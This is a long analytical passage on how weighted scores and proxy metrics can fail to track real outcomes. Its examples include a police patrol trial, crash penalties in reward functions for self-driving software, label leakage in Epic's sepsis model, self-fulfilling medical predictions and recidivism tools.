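The trial thus gives evidence that harmspot visits did more good than hotspot visits, but weaker evidence that they reduced harm at all. Even the comparison needs some care, because the researchers randomised the beats but officers chose when to visit and which of the three squares to visit. If they tended to drive to places where trouble had just begun, their visits would appear to cause harm. That might explain the $50 at the hotspots.

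### The results by type of event

Carter and colleagues also ran separate regressions for four groups of calls to the police. The table converts their coefficients to percentages. The first column of figures compares a harmspot visit with a hotspot visit, the comparison they tested. The last column adds the two coefficients, as the $38.6 figure does, to estimate the effect of a harmspot visit compared with no visit.

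| Calls about | Compared with a hotspot visit | Compared with no visit |
|---|---|---|
| Violent crime | −50% (p = 0.04) | −41% |
| Drug overdoses | −66% (p = 0.17) | −61% |
| Property crime | −29% (p = 0.08) | +15% |
| Vehicle crashes | +22% (p = 0.45) | −2% |

Violent crime fell significantly relative to the hotspots. Overdoses, property crime and crashes didn't change significantly, though crashes rose slightly. One result at p = 0.04 out of four isn't strong evidence, since four independent tests of a patrol with no effect would produce at least one result below 0.05 about 19% of the time. By the approximation above, none of the estimates in the last column is significant, though violent crime comes close.

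Property crime appears to have fallen after harmspot visits only because it rose so much after hotspot visits. The two columns support opposite conclusions about whether harmspot visits prevent theft.

The crash result surprised the researchers, since most of the visits were meant to prevent crashes. They suggest that officers parked nearby noticed minor crashes that nobody would otherwise have reported. If so, police presence raised the measured harm without raising the real harm.

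### What has no weight

The researchers dropped homicide and arson from the table because there were too few of them, which is a reasonable statistical choice. RAND's *In Broad Daylight*, which estimates the cost of US crimes in 2010, puts a murder at $9,081,677, about 77 times the experiment's whole claimed saving. The criminologist Andrew Wheeler, who has worked with Ratcliffe on tests for policing trials, advises analysts to leave a crime out of a weighted total if any group or period has fewer than five cases, because a large weight doesn't make up for small numbers. But readers still need a count of the homicides beside the total. Without it, a method that saved $118,232 in thefts and assaults could be scored a success even if there were several more killings.

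Arrests are missing too, although the researchers analysed them separately. Adding the coefficients, as before, shows that a harmspot visit was associated with 27% more arrests of White people and 51% more of Black people than no visit. Compared with hotspot visits, harmspot visits had an arrest rate 2.2 times as high for White people and 1.46 times as high for Black people, which on its own could wrongly suggest that White residents bore most of the increase. Carter and colleagues warn that in some cases officers may have patrolled a place because they had just arrested someone there.

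There is no agreed cost for an arrest, but *Criminal justice measures for economic data harmonization in substance use disorder research*, which collects cost figures for evaluating drug treatment, puts it at $2,407. At that cost, one extra arrest for every 62 visits would cancel the $38.6. Someone who thinks that most arrests prevent further crime would instead count them as a benefit. The index gives arrests a weight of zero, which few people with either view would choose.

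Ratcliffe tried adding police activity to the index by giving every pedestrian or traffic stop in Philadelphia a weight of 0.25. The figure is arbitrary, and he admits it may be far too high, since a reviewer pointed out that it makes 60 stops equal to a homicide. In one police district, the harm from serious crime fell over the decade but total harm rose, mainly because officers made many more stops. Whether that district improved therefore depends on the weight given to stops, which is implicitly zero in most indices.

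### Changing the weights

Suppose a patrol plan leads to six fewer larcenies and one more aggravated assault. With the Indianapolis weights, the change in harm is

19,537 − 6 × 3,523 = −1,601

One more aggravated assault and six fewer larcenies count as $1,601 less harm, because the table treats one aggravated assault as equal to about five and a half larcenies. RAND's costs, $91,694 for an aggravated assault and $2,246 for a larceny, equate one aggravated assault with 41 larcenies, so the same trade adds $78,218 of harm. The societal costs in the drug-treatment table equate one aggravated assault with 30 larcenies, so the trade adds $96,370.

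Most of the gap seems to come from pain and suffering. *Reducing Sexual Violence by Increasing the Supply of Toilets in Khayelitsha*, a study of a South African township, quotes a widely cited American estimate of the cost of a sexual assault: $41,252 in tangible costs, such as medical bills and lost earnings, and $199,642 in intangible costs, such as suffering. The Indianapolis weight for rape is within $5 of the tangible figure alone. Tangible costs can be a small share of the total. Cohen, Swedler and colleagues estimate in *Incidence and costs of personal and property crimes in the USA 2017* that crime cost the country $2.6 trillion that year, of which $1.95 trillion was lost quality of life. Leaving out intangible costs understates the harm of violence relative to theft.

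Newer estimates don't settle the matter. NORC's *The Personal Costs of Crime Are Lasting and Unequal* (2024) puts the average harm to a victim at $58,606 for a robbery, $49,491 for an aggravated assault and $13,892 for a sexual assault. The Indianapolis table ranks the crimes very differently, with a rape costing nearly twice as much as a robbery, although its categories don't exactly match NORC's. NORC also found that about one victim in ten has costs at least ten times the median, so a single weight for each crime averages over very different experiences.

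Other weights might well have made the experiment look better. Harmspot visits did best on violent crime, so raising its weight could have increased the $38.6, along with the uncertainty around it. A reader would need the change in each of the 13 kinds of event to check this, but the paper reports only four groups, and its violent crime group combines simple assaults, at $11,000 each, with rapes.

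### Reward points and the price of a crash

Many researchers train driving software by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries out actions and learns to repeat those that earn it more points. The researcher writes the reward function, which might award points for progress and subtract them for crashes. Knox and colleagues, whose definition of an objective function appeared earlier, surveyed 19 papers on such software and examined ten of them, dating from 2017 to 2020, in detail.

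Some driving reward functions give crashes surprisingly little weight. The reward function published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gives one point per metre of progress and, by Knox and colleagues' account, subtracts 0.00002 points for total collision damage. The penalty for wrecking the car therefore equals the reward for driving a fiftieth of a millimetre. In another paper, a car going round a roundabout at 5 metres per second earns about five points every tenth of a second and loses ten for a crash, so it can earn back the penalty in about a fifth of a second.

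To see whether such weights matter, Knox and colleagues compared a trip in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it never leaves its parking place. Almost anybody would choose the second. Nine of the ten papers gave enough information to work out the points, and in seven of those nine the trip with the crash scored higher. For the roundabout car, it scored 601.5 points, and staying parked scored −50. One of the seven scoring systems was built for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

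Getting that order right is a low bar, so they also worked out how much risk each reward function accepts. A careful driver will set off if a crash is unlikely enough and stay at home in a blizzard. Somewhere in between is an *indifference point*, the probability p of a successful trip at which driving and staying parked score the same:

value of parked = p × value of success + (1 − p) × value of crash

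Suppose a successful trip earns 10 points, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −90. Then

0 = 10p − 90(1 − p), so p = 0.9

At this point the car completes nine trips for every crash. If each trip is 10 km long and crashes happen halfway, it drives 9 × 10 + 5 = 95 km per crash. Under this reward function, a car that crashes once every 100 km scores higher than one that stays parked.

With a penalty of 90 points for a crash and a prize of 10 for a safe trip, the break-even point is one crash every 95 km. Few passengers would accept that rate, even though the weights may look cautious. To raise the break-even point to a million kilometres per crash while keeping the 10-point prize, the designer would need a penalty of about a million points.

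Only two of the nine reward functions ranked parking above crashing, so only those two had an indifference point. It was one crash every 110 metres for the function used for crossing intersections with a blocked view, and about one per kilometre for the function used for driving through crowds. For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 by multiplying that age group's rate of police-reported crashes by 37 to account for the added risk of driving drunk. Even under the strictest of the nine functions, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as those drivers would score at least as well driving as parked.

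These figures are rough because Knox and colleagues had to assume trip lengths and speeds where the papers didn't give them, but no plausible assumption would close a 2,000-fold gap.

The designers had a practical reason to keep the crash penalty small. An untrained program crashes constantly, and if it loses a million points each time, it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. They also asked the designers how they had chosen their weights. All eight groups that replied had adjusted the reward function by trial and error until they were satisfied with the driving, so the weights were never meant as a judgement of how bad a crash is.

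The points that such a reward function produces say very little about how safe the car is. Many of the researchers seem to have understood this. Eight of the papers examined in detail gave points for hints about how to drive, such as keeping to the middle of the lane, and only three of those eight reported results as total reward. The rest used other measures. (How often cars on public roads actually crash is a separate question, which needs counts of crashes and of miles driven.)

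A total score can also obscure how often a car fails to reach its destination. If cars earn points in proportion to the distance they cover, a car that always stops halfway averages the same score as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest. Knox and colleagues would much prefer the second car for their own commutes.

They suggest putting everything in dollars so that designers don't have to invent weights. Some prices already exist. In 2020, for example, the US Department of Transportation valued preventing a death at $11.6 million. But this idea has limits, since three dollar tables in the police figures gave very different prices for an assault.

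Later work suggests that the practice continued after the survey. In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) found that most papers added up the terms and others weighted them by hand. Many papers left out passengers' comfort. They also found no comprehensive method for validating a reward function, apart from Knox and colleagues' checks.

Abouelazm and colleagues recommend *rulebooks*, which rank rules by priority instead of weighting them. A rulebook might put avoiding a collision above staying in lane, and staying in lane above a smooth ride. Rulebooks avoid absurd trade-offs like CARLA's, but a strict ranking also implies a trade-off, because no gain in comfort, however large, can justify the smallest breach of a higher rule.

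### Working through a new score

A report of a weighted score should first give the change in each kind of event, with its uncertainty. Wheeler explains how to combine these by multiplying each change by its weight and each variance by the weight squared, then adding up the changes and the variances separately. If the standard errors in the earlier trade are 10 for the larcenies and 3 for the assaults, the Indianapolis weights give a total of $1,601 less harm, with a standard error of about $68,000. Nearly three quarters of the variance comes from the assaults, although their number changed by only one. A press release that gave only the $1,601 would leave out both the uncertainty and its main source.

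With the separate changes, anyone can recompute the score using other weights. It helps to try at least one published set that the vendor didn't choose, and to find the point at which the conclusion flips. Here, the improvement becomes a loss when an assault counts for more than six larcenies. The Indianapolis ratio is 5.5, so a fairly small change in either weight would be enough.

Some things that matter will have no weight in the score. The missing item might be a police stop, a passenger's fright, or something other than rearrest that a judge considers when setting bail. People who live with the system are often better at spotting these omissions than the people who built it. It also helps to check for double counting. Knox and colleagues give the example of a score that penalises both collisions and the resulting repair bills.

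The remaining weights are easier to judge when stated as exchange rates in plain words. A city council can debate whether an aggravated assault is as bad as five and a half thefts, or whether one crash every 95 km is acceptable. Very few people could say whether a crash should score −90 points.

Defenders of weighted scores reply that a police department with one free car and two troubled streets must decide whether a likely overdose matters more than a likely burglary, and that if it doesn't write its weights down, it will use unwritten ones. Even a plain count of crimes gives each crime a weight of one. Wheeler adds that patrols often affect several kinds of crime at once, so pooling the results makes more statistical sense than running many separate tests.

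These are good reasons to calculate a total, but they don't justify withholding the parts. Carter and colleagues published their weights, a partial breakdown and the arrest figures, which is why outsiders can test their headline result. Anyone who can calculate a weighted total already has the counts that went into it and can publish them in one more table.

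## Testing whether the score tracks the outcome

Publishing the parts of a score lets outsiders debate its weights, but doesn't show whether a system that scores better also does better in practice. A score can fail to track outcomes for several reasons. One is the selection of the highest-scoring option, which can cause this failure even when the score is an unbiased measure of every option.

### The best of a hundred

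Suppose a company builds 100 versions of a system, scores each one and keeps the version with the highest score. The score is imperfect:

score = true value + noise

The true value and the noise are independent, and each follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The score is fair for a version picked in advance, because the noise is as likely to raise it as to lower it.

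The winner is different. The variances of independent quantities add up, so the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score is about

2.51 × 1.41 ≈ 3.5

The true value and the noise have the same distribution, and the company sees only their sum, so on average each contributes half of the score. The winning version scores about 3.5, but its true value is about 1.8. In 2006 the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this kind of shortfall the *optimizer's curse*.

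Choosing by score is still sensible here, since a true value of 1.8 beats about 96% of the versions, but it would be a mistake to report 3.5 as the chosen version's true value. The gap between score and true value grows as more versions are compared. The highest-scoring of 1,000 versions would score about 4.6 and have a true value of about 2.3. A noisier score also widens the gap. If the noise had twice the standard deviation, the highest-scoring of 100 versions would score 5.6 and have a true value of only 1.1.

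Measuring the winner again on fresh data removes the exaggeration. The noise in the new score did not affect the choice, so it averages zero and the new score averages 1.8. This works only if the new error is independent of the old one. If an alarm won because it happened to be in shops with patient shopkeepers, counting complaints in the same shops for another year would again make it look better than it is.

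Li (2026), in *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, studied rules that treat a fixed share of people, such as giving a discount to the 20% of customers it seems most likely to keep. In simulations where the true effects were known, using the same records to choose a rule and to estimate its value made the estimates too high. Learning the rule on one part of the data and estimating its value on another reduced this bias by 58% to 92% across eight settings, seven of which shared the same background data. Splitting the data only to fit the model of outcomes, a popular partial fix, made the bias worse. Full splitting also has a limitation, because it estimates the value of the method for making rules and not of the exact rule that the company will deploy.

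### What medicine asks of a substitute

Testing on fresh data corrects for luck, but if the score measures the wrong thing, the new score will be wrong in the same way. Medical researchers have studied this problem because they often can't wait for the outcome. A trial that counts strokes may take years, so researchers may instead measure blood pressure, which responds within weeks. A measure used in place of the outcome is called a *surrogate endpoint*.

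The biostatistician Ross Prentice set out conditions for a valid surrogate in 1989. Let Z be the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true outcome. The treatment must affect both S and T, and S must help to predict T. The demanding condition, often called Prentice's criterion, is

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

In words, once you know a patient's surrogate, knowing which treatment the patient had tells you nothing more about the outcome. All of the treatment's effect on the outcome has to show up in the surrogate. In a simple linear case,

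effect on outcome = a × effect on surrogate + effect by other routes

and Prentice's criterion requires the last term to be zero. A correlation between surrogate and outcome gives at best an estimate of a, and says nothing about the other routes.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is the standard warning that a score can improve while the outcome gets worse. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, and in the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats. CAST tested two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide. It randomised only patients for whom one of the drugs had already suppressed the extra beats, and gave them either that drug or a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

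The death rate was 8.3% among treated patients and 3.5% among those on placebo. If the drugs had affected survival only by suppressing extra beats, the treated patients should have died less often. Instead, 43 of them died of arrhythmia, compared with 16 on placebo, because the drugs could themselves disturb the heart's rhythm. The link between extra beats and death was real, but confirming it in more patients would not have shown doctors what the drugs would do.

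Some surrogates are much more reliable. Many trials of different drugs have found that lowering blood pressure prevents strokes, so if a new drug of a familiar type lowers blood pressure, that is some evidence that it prevents strokes too. But even then, Prentice's criterion is hard to prove. A trial that finds no effect by other routes may have been too small to detect one. The surrogate is also measured after treatment starts, so treated and untreated patients with the same reading may differ in ways that randomisation no longer balances.

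For an AI system, Z is a change, such as new software, S is the internal score, and T is the outcome. The score can stand in for the outcome if the change affects the outcome only in ways that the score reflects. The burglar alarm failed this condition in its second year because its score did not account for how busy the extra alerts kept the guards.

### Accurate about cost, less so about illness

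The health-care algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied predicted patients' costs well but underrated how ill Black patients were. To see how much the prediction target mattered, the researchers also trained one model to predict costs and another to predict chronic conditions, then looked at the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| Model trained to predict | Share of all costs in its top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in its top 3% |
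|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Each model did better on the label it was trained to predict. A hospital that compared the models on how well they predicted cost would have chosen the cost model by a wide margin, even though that model found less illness.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers switched to a label that combined predicted cost with predicted health, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. The existing inputs were therefore good enough for the score to track illness more closely once the label included health.

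### A sepsis alert that followed the doctors

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs, and about a third of the people who die in American hospitals have it. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want early warning. Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to many of them, released a model that repeatedly calculates each patient's risk of sepsis during a hospital stay.

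Studies of such models usually report the *AUC*, the area under a curve that plots recall against the rate of false alarms. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. When University of Michigan researchers tested the model on their own hospital's patients, they got 0.63. According to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the developers had identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics or lab work. The researchers and Epic disagreed about what counts as sepsis and when it starts, though Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, did not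 accuse Epic of miscalculating.

The Michigan study, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), covered 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of them with sepsis. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). It caught 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly, the patients for whom an alert could have made the most difference. That is one such patient for every 38 stays with an alert.

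The model's inputs added to the problem because they included antibiotic orders. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so the model could raise a patient's score because the doctor had acted. Researchers call it *label leakage* when information about the answer gets into the inputs.

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues tested how much of the model's accuracy came from scores that arrived too late. They cut off the model's scores at three different times in 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan. The last cut-off was a doctor's first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, any of which can be a sign that the doctor suspects sepsis.

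| Scores included | AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Before the doctor's first order | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

About 4.9% of the stays involved sepsis, so the alerts in the last row were right about as often as a random pick would be. In 85% of sepsis cases, the doctor's first order came before the patient met the criteria.

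Leakage probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because any model will be less accurate early in a stay, when there is less data. Kamran and colleagues checked this with a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores and patient history but none of the doctors' orders. Its AUC also fell between the last two cut-offs, from 0.60 to 0.51. Epic's fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47, which suggests that leakage also contributed.

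Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations, using the model with different workflows, had published evidence that it helped patients, which is the right kind of evidence to offer. In a randomised trial at MetroHealth in Cleveland, published in 2022, Tarabichi and colleagues displayed the warning and notified a pharmacist for 285 emergency patients, and withheld both for 313 others. The first group got antibiotics sooner, after a median of 2.3 hours compared with 3.0, and spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital. The trial tested the warning together with the pharmacist, so its results don't separate the prediction's contribution from the pharmacist's. Still, the AUC at one hospital, whether poor or good, doesn't prove whether the alerts help patients at another.

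Epic released a second version in 2022. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. Counting only the scores from before the doctor's first order lowered the AUCs only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. The leakage that distorted the old model's figures seems to be mostly gone. However, more than 100 organisations were still using the old model in August 2025.

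Some of the remaining problems come from how studies count cases and predictions. The Michigan study left out 30% of sepsis cases because they began in the first hour, when no blood count was available and the new model couldn't produce a reliable score. The researchers set the alert threshold for 60% recall among the remaining cases, which is about 42% recall across all cases. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that the new version has an AUC of 0.86 when each patient is counted once, by their highest prediction, and 0.62 when every prediction is counted. Nurses and doctors have to respond to predictions as they arrive, without knowing which will be the patient's highest.

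The label still depends partly on what doctors do. Wong and colleagues counted a case as sepsis only if someone had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, so an alert that prompted those orders could make the case count as sepsis. They found no rise in recorded sepsis after the switch, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out the problem. The label's timing is also questionable. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the official onset. At two of the four health systems, the new model's typical correct alert came less than five hours before onset. Wong and colleagues' study wasn't designed to show whether fewer patients died.

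### A prediction that makes itself true

A model can also have clean inputs, a correct label and rising accuracy while it harms patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) proves that this can happen and describes a plausible case. A cancer centre gives radiotherapy to all its patients near the end of life. To spare some of them the side effects, it decides to treat only those a model predicts will live longest. The model uses the tumour's growth rate, and correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner. But those tumours are also the ones that respond to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds treatment from the patients it would help.

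To see what happens to the AUC, suppose the centre has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. In the slow group, 70 survive six months with or without radiotherapy. In the fast group, 40 survive six months with radiotherapy and 20 without it.

| | Slow-growing: alive / dead | Fast-growing: alive / dead |
|---|---|---|
| Before the model, all treated | 70 / 30 | 40 / 60 |
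| After the model, only slow treated | 70 / 30 | 20 / 80 |

When a model sorts people into two groups, its AUC is the average of the share of survivors it placed in the group with the better outlook and the share of the dead it placed in the other group.

Before: (70/110 + 60/90) / 2 = 0.65

After: (70/90 + 80/110) / 2 = 0.75

The AUC rises by 0.10, and 20 more people die. The model looks better because withholding treatment made its predictions of poor outcomes come true for more people.

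A model's score can also fall while outcomes improve. Suppose a model flags 100 people with a 40% risk of a heart attack and passes over 100 with a 10% risk. Nobody was treated before, but the flagged group now gets a drug that halves its risk. There are 20 fewer heart attacks, but the AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.60 because the two groups' risks are now closer. A hospital that monitored only the AUC might switch this model off.

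Checking *calibration*, or whether events happen as often as the model predicts, doesn't solve the problem. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated both before and after deployment changed no treatment that affected outcomes, so a useful model has to lose its calibration. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicted 40% survival for the fast group and 20% survived, a gap that would at least alert evaluators. But interpreting that drop as harm requires comparing patients before and after deployment, and anything else that changed in the meantime could explain the drop.

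The proofs cover a simple setting in which the hospital previously treated everyone or no one and the model uses a single yes-or-no feature. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave the more complicated conditions of real hospitals to later work. Still, one counterexample is enough to show that good accuracy after deployment can't by itself establish that a model is safe.

In intensive care, acting on a model's predictions could also hide later improvements in treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that refuses ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, to anyone with a predicted survival below 10%. If that rules out people who have had stem-cell transplants, more of them will die, as predicted. ECMO may improve until it could save many of them, but the hospital's records won't show this because none of them receive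 it.

### Good predictions, little change in graduation

Predictions may also have hardly any effect. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran the Dropout Early Warning System, which used more than 40 facts about each pupil in grades 6 to 9 to estimate their risk of not finishing school. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) studied nearly a decade of its records in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* and found that it ranked pupils accurately by that risk.

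To find out whether the system helped, the researchers compared pupils whose scores fell just on either side of the cutoff for a higher risk label. These pupils are nearly alike apart from the label, so if the label led schools to help them, more of those who received it should graduate. The system may have raised graduation by a few per cent, but the estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect.

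*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* points out that the department gave schools no instructions on how to act on a score, which could explain why accurate scores had so little effect. It also notes that nobody systematically recorded what the schools did. An evaluator therefore can't tell whether teachers ignored the warnings or tried to help and failed, and these problems call for different remedies.

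Perdomo and colleagues also question whether the state needed individual scores. They argue that it could have directed help just as efficiently using only facts about pupils' surroundings, such as their school and district, even if the individual predictions were highly accurate and the help worked. Dropping out in Wisconsin is closely tied to inequality between places, so a model can rank pupils across the state quite well based on which schools are disadvantaged. Officials could already identify those schools without a model.

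### Running the tests in order

The easiest test is to check when and why someone recorded each input. It should come first, because leaked information can make every later comparison look good. An input that exists because someone has already noticed the problem, such as an antibiotic order, shouldn't count towards early warning. Cutting off the data at the first human action, as Kamran and colleagues did, requires only timestamps.

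Leaks also arise when developers define the label by a formula and then give the model the measurements used in that formula. Hagmann and Riezler (2021), in *False perfection in machine prediction*, call this circular prediction. They cite a review of 22 studies of sepsis prediction, 21 of which defined sepsis by fixed rules and used data that contained the measurements in those rules. Their own experiment used a liver score that doctors assign based on the level of bilirubin in the blood. A neural network with 45 inputs predicted the score with 98.1% accuracy, but had apparently learned little except the bilirubin cut-offs.

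One way to check whether a system is just applying the definition of the right answers is to train a simple, readable model to imitate its predictions. If a few inputs reproduce the predictions almost perfectly, and the rest then contribute nothing, the system is probably just applying the definition. Another check is to blank out the suspect inputs. In a search for related patents, where citations defined the right answers, blanking the citations cut a network's F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) from 100% to 0%. A network trained without citations scored 75.9%, which is a much better guide to what the method can do without being given the answers.

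Once the inputs are clean, evaluators can compare the score with a separate record of the outcome on the same cases, including some with low scores. They can sort the cases by score and check the outcome at each level, separately for groups whose outcomes may be recorded differently. Obermeyer and colleagues found the gap this way. Scores near the cutoff for a decision need the closest check, because a score can correlate strongly with the outcome across all patients and still be a poor way to choose the top 3%. Sometimes the outcome is missing for part of the sample because of an earlier decision. For example, when a judge detains someone, evaluators can't observe whether that person would have reoffended if released.

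The extra heartbeats in CAST would have passed that comparison, so a buyer who wants to rely on the score also needs to know whether the score and the outcome move together when somebody changes the system. The best way to find out is an experiment that records both. The alarm company could install its more sensitive software in 100 randomly chosen shops and leave the other 100 alone. If points and burglary losses both rose in the first group relative to the second, the company would know that the new software had raised the score but made the outcome worse.

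For medical models, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomising caregivers instead of patients, so that some have access to the model and others don't. A doctor who sees scores for half of their patients may start to treat the other half differently. If nobody is willing to randomise, a natural experiment may be enough, such as one based on Wisconsin's risk threshold or on the different dates when Chicago's police districts got gunshot detectors. A simple before-and-after comparison is weaker, for the same reasons that Chicago's summer and winter were hard to compare.

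After a dozen experiments, each testing one change, an evaluator can plot each change's effect on the score against its effect on the outcome. If the points lie close to a line, the score is a reasonable substitute for the outcome when testing similar changes, and the company can reserve outcome trials for changes that work differently. For example, an alarm that phones the police instead of a guard would need a new trial, even if the score had predicted losses well for earlier changes.

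## Judging recidivism tools by what happens after they are used

American courts and prisons use risk scores to help decide whom to release. These scores are hard to check against outcomes because a judge may respond to a high score by keeping the person in jail, and then nobody learns whether the score was right. Researchers have still studied several tools in use, including in two randomised trials, and found much smaller benefits than one would expect from the tools' accuracy.

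### What the tools predict

COMPAS is a commercial tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* describes an experiment in which 400 people recruited online read short descriptions of real defendants and guessed who would commit another crime within two years. They were right 62% of the time, and COMPAS 65%. That comparison somewhat overstates how well people do against algorithms, since algorithms beat them in three other datasets the paper examined.

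The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is used between arrest and trial. The foundation now called Arnold Ventures paid for its development, which drew on about 750,000 cases according to the University of New Mexico's *Statewide Validation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in New Mexico*. The PSA uses a defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history to produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing a court date and one for new criminal activity, and a yes-or-no flag for new violent crime. A locally chosen formula then turns these into a recommendation to the judge. Advancing Pretrial's *Pretrial Assessment Research Summary* (2023) cites a 2019 survey in which nearly two thirds of jurisdictions used some kind of pretrial tool.

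Federal prisons use PATTERN, the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs, to sort prisoners into four risk levels. Congress required such a tool in the First Step Act of 2018. According to *Tailoring to a mandate* (2022), the developers built and tested it on 222,970 people who left prison between 2009 and 2015.

Developers usually report a recidivism tool's success as an AUC, the measure used in the sepsis studies. It is the chance that someone who was rearrested had a higher score than someone who wasn't. The National Institute of Corrections' *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) gives AUCs of 0.75 to 0.79 for PATTERN and calls this a high level of accuracy.

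An AUC measures only how well a tool ranks people. It doesn't show how many people a court would detain needlessly at a given cutoff, or whether detaining them would prevent anything. Local studies of the PSA, such as PRA's *Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County* (2025), also mostly test ranking, by checking whether people with higher scores later miss more court dates and are arrested more often.

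### Rearrest and reoffending

Utah Courts' *Utah Public Safety Assessment Frequently Asked Questions* describes the PSA as predicting whether someone "will engage in new criminal activity". In the Utah trial of the PSA, "new criminal activity" meant an arrest or citation for an offence that can carry a jail sentence. The National Institute of Justice's *Predicting Recidivism* describes PATTERN as assessing the risk of "engaging in crime", but its developers count a new arrest or a return to federal custody within three years. Many crimes never lead to an arrest, and some people who are arrested are innocent.

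How much this matters depends on where the police look. Suppose 100 people return to each of two neighbourhoods, and 40 in each commit a crime. Police patrol the first neighbourhood heavily and arrest 20 of its 40 offenders. In the second, they arrest 10. A tool that gives everyone in the first neighbourhood a high score and everyone in the second a low one has an AUC for rearrest of

(20/30 + 90/170) / 2 = 0.60

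Its AUC for reoffending is

(40/80 + 60/120) / 2 = 0.50

The tool has learned where police make arrests, not who commits crimes. It would score 0.60 again on new people from the same neighbourhoods.

Real tools don't work this crudely, but their inputs can bring in the same information. Algorithms leave out race, but Stevenson and Doleac (2019) point out in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* that prior convictions probably reflect racially unequal policing and prosecution as much as actual crime. If the same unequal policing continues after release, it will make the predictions look accurate. Comparing the tool's accuracy for Black and White people can't detect this either if the test measures reoffending by rearrest.

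Missed court dates are a more reliable label because the court knows who turned up. However, the Utah trial counted a missed date only if the court issued a warrant.

### People in jail have no outcome to record

The *selective labels* problem arises when an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. Suppose a court handles 1,000 defendants and a tool flags 300 of them as high risk. The judges, who haven't seen the scores, release 700 people and detain 300.

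| | Released, rearrest | Released, no rearrest | Detained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 48 | 72 | 180 |
| Not flagged | 92 | 488 | 120 |

Among the 120 people who were both flagged and released, police rearrested 48, so the tool's precision appears to be 40%. But nobody knows how many of the 180 flagged people in jail would have had a new arrest. If that number is x, precision for everyone the tool flagged is

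(48 + x) / 300

which could be anything from 16% to 76%. Recall is just as uncertain. It is 34% among the people released, but anywhere from 18% to 71% among all defendants.

The error could go either way. Some people may be in jail because they threatened a witness, which the tool doesn't take into account, and they would be riskier than their scores indicate. Others may be there because they couldn't raise $500, and may be no riskier than people who could. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) calls these missing outcomes indeterminate. Researchers can estimate them from the outcomes of similar people whom judges released, but this assumes that the judges had no other relevant information.

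### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Comparing lenient and strict judges can recover some of the missing outcomes. Suppose a court assigns cases roughly at random, so each judge gets a similar mix. Lenient judges release 900 of their 1,000 defendants, and police rearrest 180 of those released. Strict judges release 800 of their 1,000, and police rearrest 150 of those released.

A researcher can take the 900 people whom the lenient judges released and remove the 100 with the highest risk scores. If police had rearrested 45 of those 100, they had rearrested 135 of the remaining 800. The strict judges also released 800 people, but police rearrested 150 of them. The tool therefore did better than the strict judges at choosing the extra 100 people to detain, and the researcher didn't have to guess anyone's outcome.

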